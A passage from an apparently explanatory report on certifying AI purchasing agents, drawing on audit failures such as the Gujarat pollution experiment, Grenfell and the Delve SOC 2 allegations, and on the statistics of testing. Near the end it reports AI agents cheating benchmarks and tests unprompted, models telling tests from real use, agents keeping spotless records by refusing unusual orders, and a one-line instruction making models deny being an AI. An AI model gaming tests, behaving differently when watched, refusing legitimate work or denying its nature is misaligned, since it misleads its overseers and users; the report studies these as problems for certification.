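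The second comparison uses a rule that changed with the car's model year. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping a car's diagnostic memory, but its self-checks then stay incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. The test allowed two incomplete self-checks in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one in newer cars, so the trick was easier with the older ones. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on those for the newer ones.

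New garages responded most strongly to competition. Each nearby competitor raised the pass rate at an established garage by about 0.07 percentage points, and at a garage in its first year by 0.22 points more than that. New garages with no competitors nearby were, if anything, stricter than average, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the difference. A market for agent certificates would consist largely of new certifiers looking for their first clients.

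In Strausz's model, competition threatens honest certification because it lowers fees. Garages in New York could not lower their fees, but competition still made them more lenient. A minimum fee for certifying AI agents would therefore not be enough to keep certifiers honest if operators could still choose the one most likely to pass their agents.

#### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had much the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. They graded the risk of bonds and other debts for investors, but the company or bank issuing the debt usually paid for the grade. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn that found bond ratings rose when a third agency entered the market.

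Duflo and colleagues describe two further studies. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities built from bundles of other debts. The team that monitored these securities after their sale judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that first rated them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

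Becker and Milbourn's finding fits Strausz's warning about competition. But the rating business already had very few firms, and their ratings were still inaccurate. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American experience that even very concentrated markets need regulatory oversight.

#### Other work for the same client

Andersen allegedly got lucrative additional work from Enron in return for favourable audits. After the scandal, the US passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Strausz argues that this restriction may backfire, because an auditor with less profitable work has less to lose from a scandal.

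Whether the extra work makes an auditor more or less honest depends on who can take it away. A consulting contract that the client can cancel after an unwelcome report gives the auditor a reason to go easy on the client, while income it would lose only after public exposure gives it a reason to be honest. Consulting for the audited client mostly encourages leniency, because the client will see an unwelcome report long before the public learns of a false one. An agent certifier that also sold operators help with passing its own examination would have the same conflict of interest.

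### Examinations that never happen

A certifier can also cheat without taking a bribe, by collecting its normal fee and skipping the work. In January 2002, the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle after it emerged that a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. According to Strausz, the laboratory mainly wanted to cut costs.

TRUSTe, an American company, sold websites a seal showing that they met its privacy standards, and promised to review each site every year. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe missed more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and 2013. It also accused TRUSTe of misrepresenting itself as a non-profit. Techdirt's *TRUSTe Pays Up $200k To Settle Charges Of 'Deceiving Consumers'* explains that TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but let websites keep describing it as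 a non-profit.

TRUSTe settled the case in November 2014, agreeing to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. That was less than $200 for each missed review, and may not have been much more than TRUSTe saved by skipping them. The order also barred it from further misrepresenting how it certified sites. According to the FTC, some of the seals covered serious obligations, including a federal law on children's privacy. The complaint does not establish how many of the unreviewed sites had broken the privacy standards. Many may still have met them, but their visitors were relying on a check that TRUSTe had not made that year.

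Skipped renewals would matter more for agents than for most websites, because an operator may replace an agent's model several times between reviews. They are also harder for buyers to notice than a false first certificate, since the mark was once genuine and has not changed.

### Assigning auditors at random

Pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat had both problems. Clients could shop for lenient auditors, and auditors often skipped the work. Duflo and colleagues tested a system there in which clients no longer chose or paid their auditors.

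Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Auditors had to renew their approval every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their approval for inaccurate reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants paid an average of about 24,000, so auditors were evidently leaving out some of the measurements.

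The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were due for this kind of audit. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Source of payment | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
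| Back-checks | None | On 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

In a **back-check**, someone else repeats an auditor's measurement unannounced. Staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which plants would get one. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors were paid the top rate and the least accurate quarter the lowest.

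Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit for airborne particles, and had put 73% of them in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 59% of readings above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings in ordinary audits falsely showed compliance.

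Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread.) The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was too small to distinguish from no change.

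The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants were also the most likely to be punished if a report was accurate. The board threatened to close a plant, or ordered its power cut off, less than 10% of the time when a reading was under 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when it was over 10 times the limit. The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings, although they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

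Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms only as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They doubt some parts would work alone. An auditor could simply pocket a higher fee, and back-checks would be a weak incentive if plants still preferred lenient auditors and could choose them. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But this was not a randomised comparison, and other things could have changed at the turn of the year.

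The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. Two years may be too short to see how people would learn to get around the reform. For example, auditors might eventually start bribing the back-checkers.

A scheme for agents, such as AIUC-1, could copy the Gujarat package by collecting operators' fees in a pool, assigning each operator an examiner at random and repeating a share of the tests. In Gujarat the money came from funds raised for the study, so a permanent scheme would have to make operators pay into the pool without letting them choose who gets paid from it. Repeating the tests would also be harder for agents than for factories. Two teams can sample the same factory's waste water ten days apart and expect broadly similar results, but an operator may change its agent between tests.

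India has since adopted one part of the idea nationally. Under rules issued in August 2025 by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), registered environmental auditors are assigned to projects at random. The rules leave audit fees and how firms pay them to later guidelines. An auditor's duties under the rules also include audits assigned by the firm behind a project, which could let some firms choose their own auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could weaken the auditors' credibility.

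### When a good name pays

Even under Gujarat's usual system, some auditors told the truth. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 audit firms' reports on plants that had hired them directly with back-checks at the same plants. Fifteen of the firms underreported pollution on average. The worst understated it by about one and a half standard deviations, while the best showed no sign of bias.

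Accurate auditors seem to have earned more than the others, even though most plants wanted low readings. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th percentile, and also earned more for consulting work. With only 17 firms to compare, the difference in audit fees could be due to chance.

The stronger evidence is that, in the same comparison, plants with the more accurate auditor faced 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders or the loss of their electricity supply. The difference remained when Duflo and colleagues accounted for the pollution the board had previously measured at each plant. They suggest that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to signal to the board that they would comply, while dirtier plants settled for cheap and lenient ones.

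This signal could work only because the board knew which auditors to believe. Its head told the researchers that some auditors were good and some were bad, and that the board could tell them apart. The board also inspected about 80% of the plants each year, so it could compare its own readings with the auditors' reports.

Shops that accept marked agents could build up similar knowledge if each mark names its certifier. A single disputed order proves little, but a large shop could compare the share of bad orders among agents from different certifiers. If one certifier's agents have a 5% share and another's have 15%, with a thousand orders from each group, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The shop could then stop accepting the second certifier's mark without having to prove that any particular certificate was false. But shops can judge only the conduct they see, so a certifier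 could still sell false assurances about what happens to a customer's data.

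## How laboratories and auditors are themselves checked

Accreditors are supposed to catch certifiers that sell false assurances. They assess both laboratories and certifiers and publish lists of those that pass. The British government has appointed a single national accreditor, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). In the United States, a certifier can choose among several accreditors, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) and the International Accreditation Service (IAS).

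### From application to accreditation

Accreditors apply a different international standard to each kind of work, and have one of their own to meet:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | In the coffee-machine case |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A laboratory that measures how much current leaks from the machine |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | An inspector who visits the factory |
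| ISO/IEC 17021 | Certifiers of management systems | A firm that certifies how the agent's operator manages data security |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A firm that certifies the purchasing agent itself |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | UKAS, ANAB or IAS |

An application typically goes through these steps:

1. The applicant names the exact work for which it wants accreditation. A certificate that IAS (2026) issued to Securisea CB, a certifier in Maryland, covers a single discipline, information security management. It lists the general standard for certifiers, a second standard for certifiers in that discipline (ISO/IEC 27006-1), and the standard to which Securisea certifies its clients (ISO/IEC 27001).
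2. Assessors read the applicant's procedures and records, check its equipment and its employees' qualifications, and look for conflicts of interest.
3. They watch the applicant's staff at work. This is called **witnessing**. At a laboratory they watch a test, and with a certifier they go along to an audit of one of its clients.
4. Laboratories also take **proficiency tests**, in which many laboratories measure the same sample.
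5. The applicant corrects any faults, and the accreditor decides whether to accredit it.
6. The accreditor comes back at intervals. Securisea's accreditation runs on a four-year cycle with periodic assessments.

The organiser of a proficiency test compares each laboratory's result, x, with an accepted value, X, and commonly calculates a score

z = (x − X) / σ

where σ is the spread of results that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 normally passes, and one beyond 3 in either direction fails. Suppose the accepted leakage current is 0.50 milliamps and σ is 0.02. A laboratory that reports 0.53 scores 1.5 and passes, while one that reports 0.57 scores 3.5 and fails.

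Proficiency testing is good at finding laboratories that can't measure properly, but poor at finding those that can and still skew results in their clients' favour. The laboratory usually knows which sample is the test, and nobody is paying it for a favourable answer on that sample.

Witnessing has the same weakness. A laboratory that runs 20 tests a week completes more than 4,000 in four years. An assessor who watches one of them sees about 0.02% of the work, and the staff know they are being watched. The auditors in the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, never knew which of their readings someone would repeat. Accreditation mainly establishes that a body can do the work and has sound procedures, and it leaves most individual results unchecked.

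### Suspension and withdrawal

An accreditor that finds serious faults can suspend or withdraw accreditation. UKAS's *Sanctions* explains that a suspension usually lasts up to three months, or up to nine in exceptional cases. A body that loses its accreditation has to apply again and go through a full assessment.

UKAS does use these powers. Its *Organisations under sanction* (2026), a list updated weekly, showed 21 withdrawals in the year to 24 September 2026 and 21 suspensions still in force. Norse Commercial Services, a testing and inspection firm in Norwich, went from suspension to withdrawal in ten days. But only two of the 21 withdrawals concerned certifiers. The rest concerned laboratories, medical services and inspection bodies, including many small asbestos firms.

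ANAB's record of suspended certifiers contains even less evidence that accreditors catch bad audits. It lists seven suspensions from October 2022 to October 2025, and gives the reason as "voluntary" for six and "financial" for one. A voluntary suspension can still follow a real problem. UKAS, for instance, grants one when a body finds it temporarily can't meet the standard, perhaps because key technical staff have left.

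A shop learns less from a sanction than it might expect. Certificates that the body issued earlier normally remain valid unless they were issued incorrectly. An agent could therefore keep its mark for months after its certifier's suspension, and the shop's software would detect this only if it looked up the certifier as well as the agent. UKAS also has confidentiality agreements with the bodies it assesses and can't announce why it imposed a sanction, so the shop can't distinguish a suspension for faked audits from one for a lapse in record-keeping. UKAS says this secrecy lets assessments take place openly, which is a fair point, since a laboratory that expected to read its faults in the press would try harder to hide them.

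Some bodies also ignore suspension. IAS's *False Claims of Accreditation* reports that a suspended organisation in Saudi Arabia was still using the IAS mark in August 2026. Anyone relying on the mark therefore has to check the accreditor's own list.

The payment problem also exists at this level, because accredited bodies pay their accreditor. UKAS has a separate kind of suspension for bodies that don't pay. British certifiers have little choice of accreditor, which should make it harder to shop for a lenient one. American certifiers have more choice, and the New York garages became more lenient when their customers had more choice. Nothing in the ANAB or IAS records shows that accreditors have done the same, but a scheme for agents could avoid the question by naming the accreditors it accepts.

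On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation took over the roles of the two international associations that accreditors used to belong to (UKAS, 2026).

### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The public inquiry examined a chain of trust much like the one behind a conduct mark. Arconic had made the panels on the outside of the building, and the British Board of Agrément (BBA) had certified them. UKAS accredited the BBA and also assessed the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a laboratory that fire-tested building materials.

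The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's first report, in 2019, identified Arconic's cladding panels as the main reason the flames spread so fast. According to the inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, Arconic used the BBA certificate to market the panels in Britain from early 2008 until after the fire. In April 2014 it sent a copy of the certificate to Harley, the company that installed the cladding on the tower.

The inquiry also criticised the accreditor, UKAS. BMTA's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry report learnings for the TIC sector* (2024), a summary by a trade body for testing laboratories, reports that the inquiry found UKAS "too lenient" towards the BBA. UKAS failed to follow its own policy of watching the BRE carry out a live test every four years. It also relied heavily on accredited bodies to find and report their own weaknesses, so checking at the top of the chain again depended on self-declaration. The flaws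 in its assessments of both bodies persisted after the fire.

UKAS had repeatedly raised findings about the BRE laboratory's work since 2005, the Grenfell inquiry heard, according to The Independent. Lorraine Turner, UKAS's accreditation director, agreed in evidence that a 2021 UKAS report appeared to show that the BRE had not learned from the past. Inside Housing's *Testing regulator wrote damning report of BRE after Grenfell Inquiry revelations* describes that report as "fairly damning". It came from a special assessment that UKAS ordered after learning from an Inside Housing article that an important cladding test carried out at the laboratory had been withdrawn.

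An accreditor can therefore find every problem and still fail, if its findings have little consequence. Sixteen years of such findings leave the penalty, F in the stay-out condition, near zero, and no amount of extra inspection makes up for that. The evidence doesn't establish that stricter accreditation would have kept the panels off the tower, because builders, regulators and manufacturers made their own decisions about them.

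UKAS's *United Kingdom Accreditation Service statement on BBA suspension* (2026) confirms that UKAS suspended all of the BBA's accreditation on 26 February 2026. The BBA was still on the list of suspended bodies in late September. It first told its customers that the suspension had nothing to do with its competence or its ability to work as a certifier. UKAS then asked it to confirm that the suspension applied to all of its work under all four standards, according to the BBA's *Temporary suspension of UKAS accreditation* (2026). The BBA continues to work without accreditation during the suspension.

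By May, BBA was calling the suspension unprecedented in its history. Its account also covered a change in its corporate structure and its dealings with UKAS during the transition. The suspension shows that an accreditor will act against a prominent certifier, though it isn't evidence about a certificate from 2008. It also shows how little a builder who holds one of that certifier's certificates can find out about the reason.

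### SOC 2 reports and Delve

AI companies that sell to large businesses are often asked for a SOC 2 report, which describes how a company protects its customers' data and whether the protections work. A "Type II" report covers how they worked over a period, often a few months. A SOC 2 report is a signed opinion from a licensed accountant, who must have tested the company's controls independently. It is not a certification, as Amy Pawlicki of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) stresses in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. No accreditor oversees the accountant. The checks are instead state licensing and **peer review**, in which other accountants examine a sample of a firm's work.

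Dozens of software companies now help clients prepare for these examinations. One of them, Delve, founded in 2023 by two MIT dropouts, promised to use AI to get companies compliant in days. It raised $32 million in July 2025, and its clients included well-known AI start-ups.

In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to say that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. In March 2026 a client writing as DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), an analysis of the files put together with people at other client companies. Of the 575 files, 494 were SOC 2 reports, and 493 of those reports contained the same stock sentence about security software. That sentence comes from the part in which a company describes its own systems, where some borrowing of standard language is normal.

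The 259 Type II reports are the more damaging evidence because their identical text is in the auditor's tests and conclusions. Every report stated that there had been no security incidents, no changes of staff in key roles and no customer departures, so the auditor could not test the controls for those events. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word each time. Some drafts contained the auditor's final opinion before the client had supplied a description of its company.

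Delve denied wrongdoing, first in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*. Its chief executive later gave a fuller account on behalf of both founders (Kaushik, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*). The two sides disagree on almost everything except where the spreadsheet came from:

| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' conclusions | Delve wrote them in advance, and audit firms signed them | Delve supplies drafts based on auditors' templates; licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports |
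| Identical wording | Nobody examined the clients individually | Overlap is normal when clients adopt the same standard controls |
| Ready-made board minutes and forms | They are fake evidence | They are starting points for clients to edit |
| Audit firms | They are overseas "certification mills" with American addresses | They are independent, accredited firms that other platforms also use |
| The spreadsheet | It is Delve's own | It is Delve's own, but an attacker posing as a customer took it |

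Delve's point about standard controls explains why 259 companies might list the same protections, but not why they would all have had the same uneventful few months. If each company independently had a 98% chance of losing no customers during its period, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be about 0.5% (0.98^259).

The stronger defence is that these were drafts, which an auditor might have corrected after doing the tests. DeepDelver anticipated this and compared drafts with finished reports that clients had made available. In one pair, the only difference was the audit firm's digital signature. That supports the allegation for the reports compared, but DeepDelver doesn't document this comparison for all 494. To establish whether the auditors tested anything, someone would need to see their working papers.

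DeepDelver is also not a neutral witness. By its own account, the client company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, published a page listing security measures it didn't have, and kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to a customer's questionnaire. The admission was embarrassing, which makes the post more believable in one respect. It also shows what the report was worth to a buyer who didn't much care whether it was true. Some large customers ticked a box without opening the report, but others asked for the evidence behind it, and the company lost several deals because it had none.

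The price might have made a careful buyer suspicious. Delve first offered $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor. The lower price included an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour security test. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the test, the tester's time would have been paid at only $30 an hour. According to DeepDelver, the test never took place.

Kaushik's statement admitted that the company had "moved quickly to scale" and fallen short of its own standard. It said the company was dropping audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering free re-audits to all active customers, and stopping any automation that touched auditors' work. Kaushik still called the posts a smear campaign built on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". In December, according to an email that DeepDelver reproduces, he had blamed human error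 for making the spreadsheet public. Both explanations could be true if an attacker downloaded a file that Delve had left open.

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* reports that the other founder, Selin Kocalar, described this as "parting ways". A class action naming Delve followed in a Californian federal court on 21 April, according to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* by Wemoral, which sells whistleblowing software. Neither the investor's departure nor the lawsuit establishes what Delve or its auditors did.

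Even an honest Type II report shows only that particular controls worked during a limited period, which is less than many customers assumed. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), points out that such a report was never a guarantee of security.

### Comparing five reports

In February 2026, a month before DeepDelver's post, the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warned that software vendors were steering clients to small accounting firms that signed large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said "you can compare any five" of these reports and find them all the same apart from the client's logo.

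Peer review should catch copied reports, but it may not. Reviewers examine working papers and interview staff, and according to the AICPA, they must include SOC 2 work when a firm does it. However, a copied report can look competent until it is compared with another copy, so a reviewer who opens only one file may see nothing wrong.

*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) reports advice the AICPA gave reviewers in May. A reviewer who finds signs of elevated risk, such as implausibly short timetables, should consider comparing several SOC 2 files, often about five, from different partners in the firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work doesn't meet professional standards, and the firm may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its finished work. The AICPA also planned to begin contacting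 reviewers in June before they examined firms with SOC 2 clients. Its guidance doesn't mention Delve.

A review of five files will usually expose a firm that copies most of its reports, but not one that copies only occasionally. The reviewer needs at least two copies in the sample to notice the copying. If half of a firm's many reports are copies, five files picked at random have about an 81% chance of including two or more. If a tenth are copies, the chance is only 8%. Software could avoid the sampling problem by comparing every report a firm signs in a year, at little cost. However, the reports are confidential, so somebody would need the right to collect them.

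Peer review also covers only the firms that take part in it. Pawlicki says that an accountant who signs boilerplate without doing the work and isn't enrolled in peer review is breaking state law, as is anyone who signs while pretending to be an accountant. State authorities are responsible for catching them, but can act only after hearing about them.

The AICPA is considering a "SOC Quality Center", which could serve as a badge for accounting firms that do SOC work properly. The badge would become valuable for the same reason as the reports those firms issue.

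### What these checks have improved

Accreditation has removed bodies that fell short, as the UKAS list shows, and has given buyers a public place to look up the rest. A laboratory learns from proficiency tests how far its measurements are from other laboratories', which it could hardly discover alone.

A count of withdrawals can't show whether accredited bodies produce more truthful results. A fair test would send identical samples, disguised as ordinary customers' work, to accredited and unaccredited laboratories. The AICPA says that a programme in which experts re-examine peer reviewers' work has improved both the reviewers and the firms since the mid-2010s, but its article gives no figures. The Gujarat experiment provides better evidence that checking auditors can work. Official approval alone had not stopped the auditors there from reporting falsely.

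### Accreditation for AI auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to run its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021, as Securisea's second standard does for information security. Certifiers were seeking accreditation for this work before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. ANAB records that DNV, a large certification company, applied in February 2024 and withdrew that November.

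With an accredited certificate of this kind, the coffee shop knows that a competent auditor has examined how the agent's operator manages AI. As a management-system certificate, it doesn't cover how the agent shops. The accreditor doesn't check that either, only whether the auditor can judge a management system.

Accreditation for testing how agents behave would have to come under the standards for laboratories or for product certifiers. Those standards are general, so someone would still have to supply a test method for agents and a way to tell whether a laboratory applies it correctly. Proficiency tests could help. An organiser could build a shopping agent with a planted fault, such as making an unapproved purchase in 3% of orders, and send the same frozen copy to every laboratory.

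Scoring the results would be harder than for a coffee machine, because the agent doesn't behave the same way every time. If two equally competent laboratories each ran 100 orders, the first could easily see one unapproved purchase and the second five. The organiser would have to allow for that variation before failing a laboratory, or require many more orders. It would also need to keep the planted faults secret and change them often, since a laboratory that knew what to look for would find them.

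These tests would still show only how well a laboratory can test an agent that nobody is paying it to pass. To check the laboratory's work for paying clients, an accreditor would have to repeat some of its ordinary tests without warning, on the exact version of the agent the laboratory examined. Either the laboratory or the operator would therefore have to keep a working copy of every certified agent. The owner of a mark could require this in its contracts. It could also appoint a separate accreditor to repeat the tests, whereas AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, accredits its own auditors.

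## What testing can show about an agent's conduct

Suppose an honest and competent accredited laboratory runs 5,000 test orders through the agent that buys coffee machines and finds no unapproved purchase. The agent may still make unapproved purchases. If it makes one in every 10,000 orders on average, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 tests will find none.

### What a clean run proves

If an agent fails with probability p on each order, and one order has no bearing on the next, the chance that n orders all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

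(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) dates limits of this kind to 1934 and cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on the very large number of trials needed to demonstrate a very small failure rate.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million orders at that rate |
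|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A single failure in 5,000 tests would raise the limit from 0.06% to about 0.095%. A claim of "0% failures" means little unless the certificate also gives the number of tests.

Whether 5,000 tests are enough depends on what a failure costs. The coffee shop breaks even when about 14% of marked orders are bad, so 20 clean tests would be almost enough. For an agent that manages savings, where one mistake might cost $50,000, a failure rate of 0.06% means an expected loss of $30 per use. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests, which would cost $30,000 at 10 cents each to run and grade.

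### Why test orders differ from real ones

The formula requires independent tests, and tests of agents often come in groups. A laboratory might write 500 shopping scenarios and run each ten times. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the laboratory has only 500 tests, and the upper limit is 0.6% instead of 0.06%. More generally, if outcomes within groups of m tests have correlation ρ, then n tests are worth roughly

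n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 5,000 tests are worth about 900. Steps within one task raise the same problem. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, collected 19,200 answers from 4,800 conversations and cautioned that the four answers in each conversation were not independent replications.

The formula also requires tests that resemble real use. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how much invented tests can differ from real use. It asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies asked directly. Others asked the speaker about being married, or suggested a video call. The human questions averaged 0.85 on a measure of how much the questions differed in meaning, compared with 0.53 for a set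 written mostly by an AI model.

Across 17 text models, the phrasing of the direct questions explained 26% of the variation in whether a model admitted to being an AI, while the choice of model explained 18%. A laboratory that tested with a few standard phrasings could easily rank the models wrongly. The test scenarios behind a certificate such as AIUC-1 are also a sample of what an agent might meet, and somebody has to show that the sample is representative.

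Real use can also produce kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. A classic estimate of the chance that the next session will contain a new kind is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of sessions so far)

If six kinds of failure have each turned up once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. Its simulations draw sessions at random from a fixed collection of 4,961, so the true chance is known, but a certifier can't draw at random from orders that customers haven't placed yet.

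Hostile users widen the gap because they search for failures. Suppose one product description in a million would trick the agent into an unapproved purchase. A test of 5,000 random descriptions has a 99.5% chance of including none of them, but a fraudster who finds one can use it on every agent that visits their page. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can by itself limit misconduct after certification if an adversary keeps access to the system and inspections stop.

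### Retakes and Goodhart's law

An operator whose agent fails the test can simply try again. Suppose an agent makes an unapproved purchase in 1% of orders, and a laboratory requires 230 clean orders in a row. The agent has about a 10% chance of passing. If the operator can take the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

An operator that learns something from each failure will do better than that.

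A longer test can make up for retakes if the laboratory knows about them. Requiring about 450 clean orders instead of 230 would bring the chance of a wrong pass in ten tries back down to 10%. But an operator that failed at one laboratory could go to another without mentioning it, so the owner of the mark would need a register of every attempt.

Charging for each attempt also helps, because a bad agent usually needs more attempts to pass. An agent that fails once in 10,000 orders passes the 230-order test about 98% of the time, so at $5,000 an attempt its operator pays about $5,100 on average for a pass. The bad agent's operator pays about $50,000. That wouldn't deter an operator who expects to gain $200,000 from the mark, and charging doesn't help at all if operators can practise on the test questions privately.

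AI developers have already used retakes where a good score brings publicity. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before launching Llama 4. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best added about 50 points to the top score, enough to win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal model.

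Luck alone can produce much of this gain. If K equally good variants get scores with normally distributed random error of standard deviation σ, the best score is expected to exceed the average by σ times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. For 27 variants, this is about 2σ. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used real Arena matches to estimate a gain of 32 to 56 points from 27 variants, depending on how the evaluation worked. Reducing the noise in a test reduces the gain from repeating it.

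**Goodhart's law** is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Retakes are a mild case, since the operator need not change the agent. Agents that score well without doing what the test is supposed to measure do more damage. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to audit ten popular agent benchmarks. The tool found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task.

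This can happen even when the operator is honest. Wang and colleagues report that one coding model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers, and that the evaluator METR saw two leading models cheat unprompted in more than 30% of test runs. Repairing the tests can help. On four better-designed benchmarks, Wang and colleagues cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly all to under 10%. On two of those, their tool could find no way to cheat after three rounds of repairs, though an operator seeking a valuable certificate might search harder than the tool did.

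Tests of conduct can also be distorted in another way, because an agent breaks no rules if it does nothing. An operator could get a spotless record by making its agent refuse every slightly unusual order or ask its user to confirm each step. The laboratory would also have to measure how many legitimate orders the agent completes.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

From 2008 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software fully switched on the emissions controls only during official tests. The cars passed in the laboratory, but researchers who measured them on the road found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the American limit. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of breaking the Clean Air Act.

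More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, because the car would have passed even 300,000 of them. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate under test conditions, and that bound applies on the road only if the car behaves the same way there. AI models can often distinguish a test from real use, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that this has had only modest effects on that model's behaviour so far.

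The equivalent of a road test would be to check a random sample of the agent's real orders against what its users had approved. This would also avoid the problem of unrealistic scenarios, but it would require access to customers' records and could begin only after the agent had started spending people's money.

### Which agent the certificate covers

A test result applies only to the exact agent the laboratory tested. An agent consists of a model, written instructions called a system prompt, and the tools it can use. The operator can change any of these.

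Conduct can differ greatly between models, even models from the same company. In *RealityTest*, OpenAI's GPT-4o admitted to being an AI in 13% of cases, while its later GPT-5.1 did so in 86%. Instructions matter just as much. *RealityTest* also took the six models that had disclosed most often, three for text and three for speech, and added one sentence telling them never to say they were an AI. Their disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from nearly 90% with no assigned role to below 5% with the added sentence.

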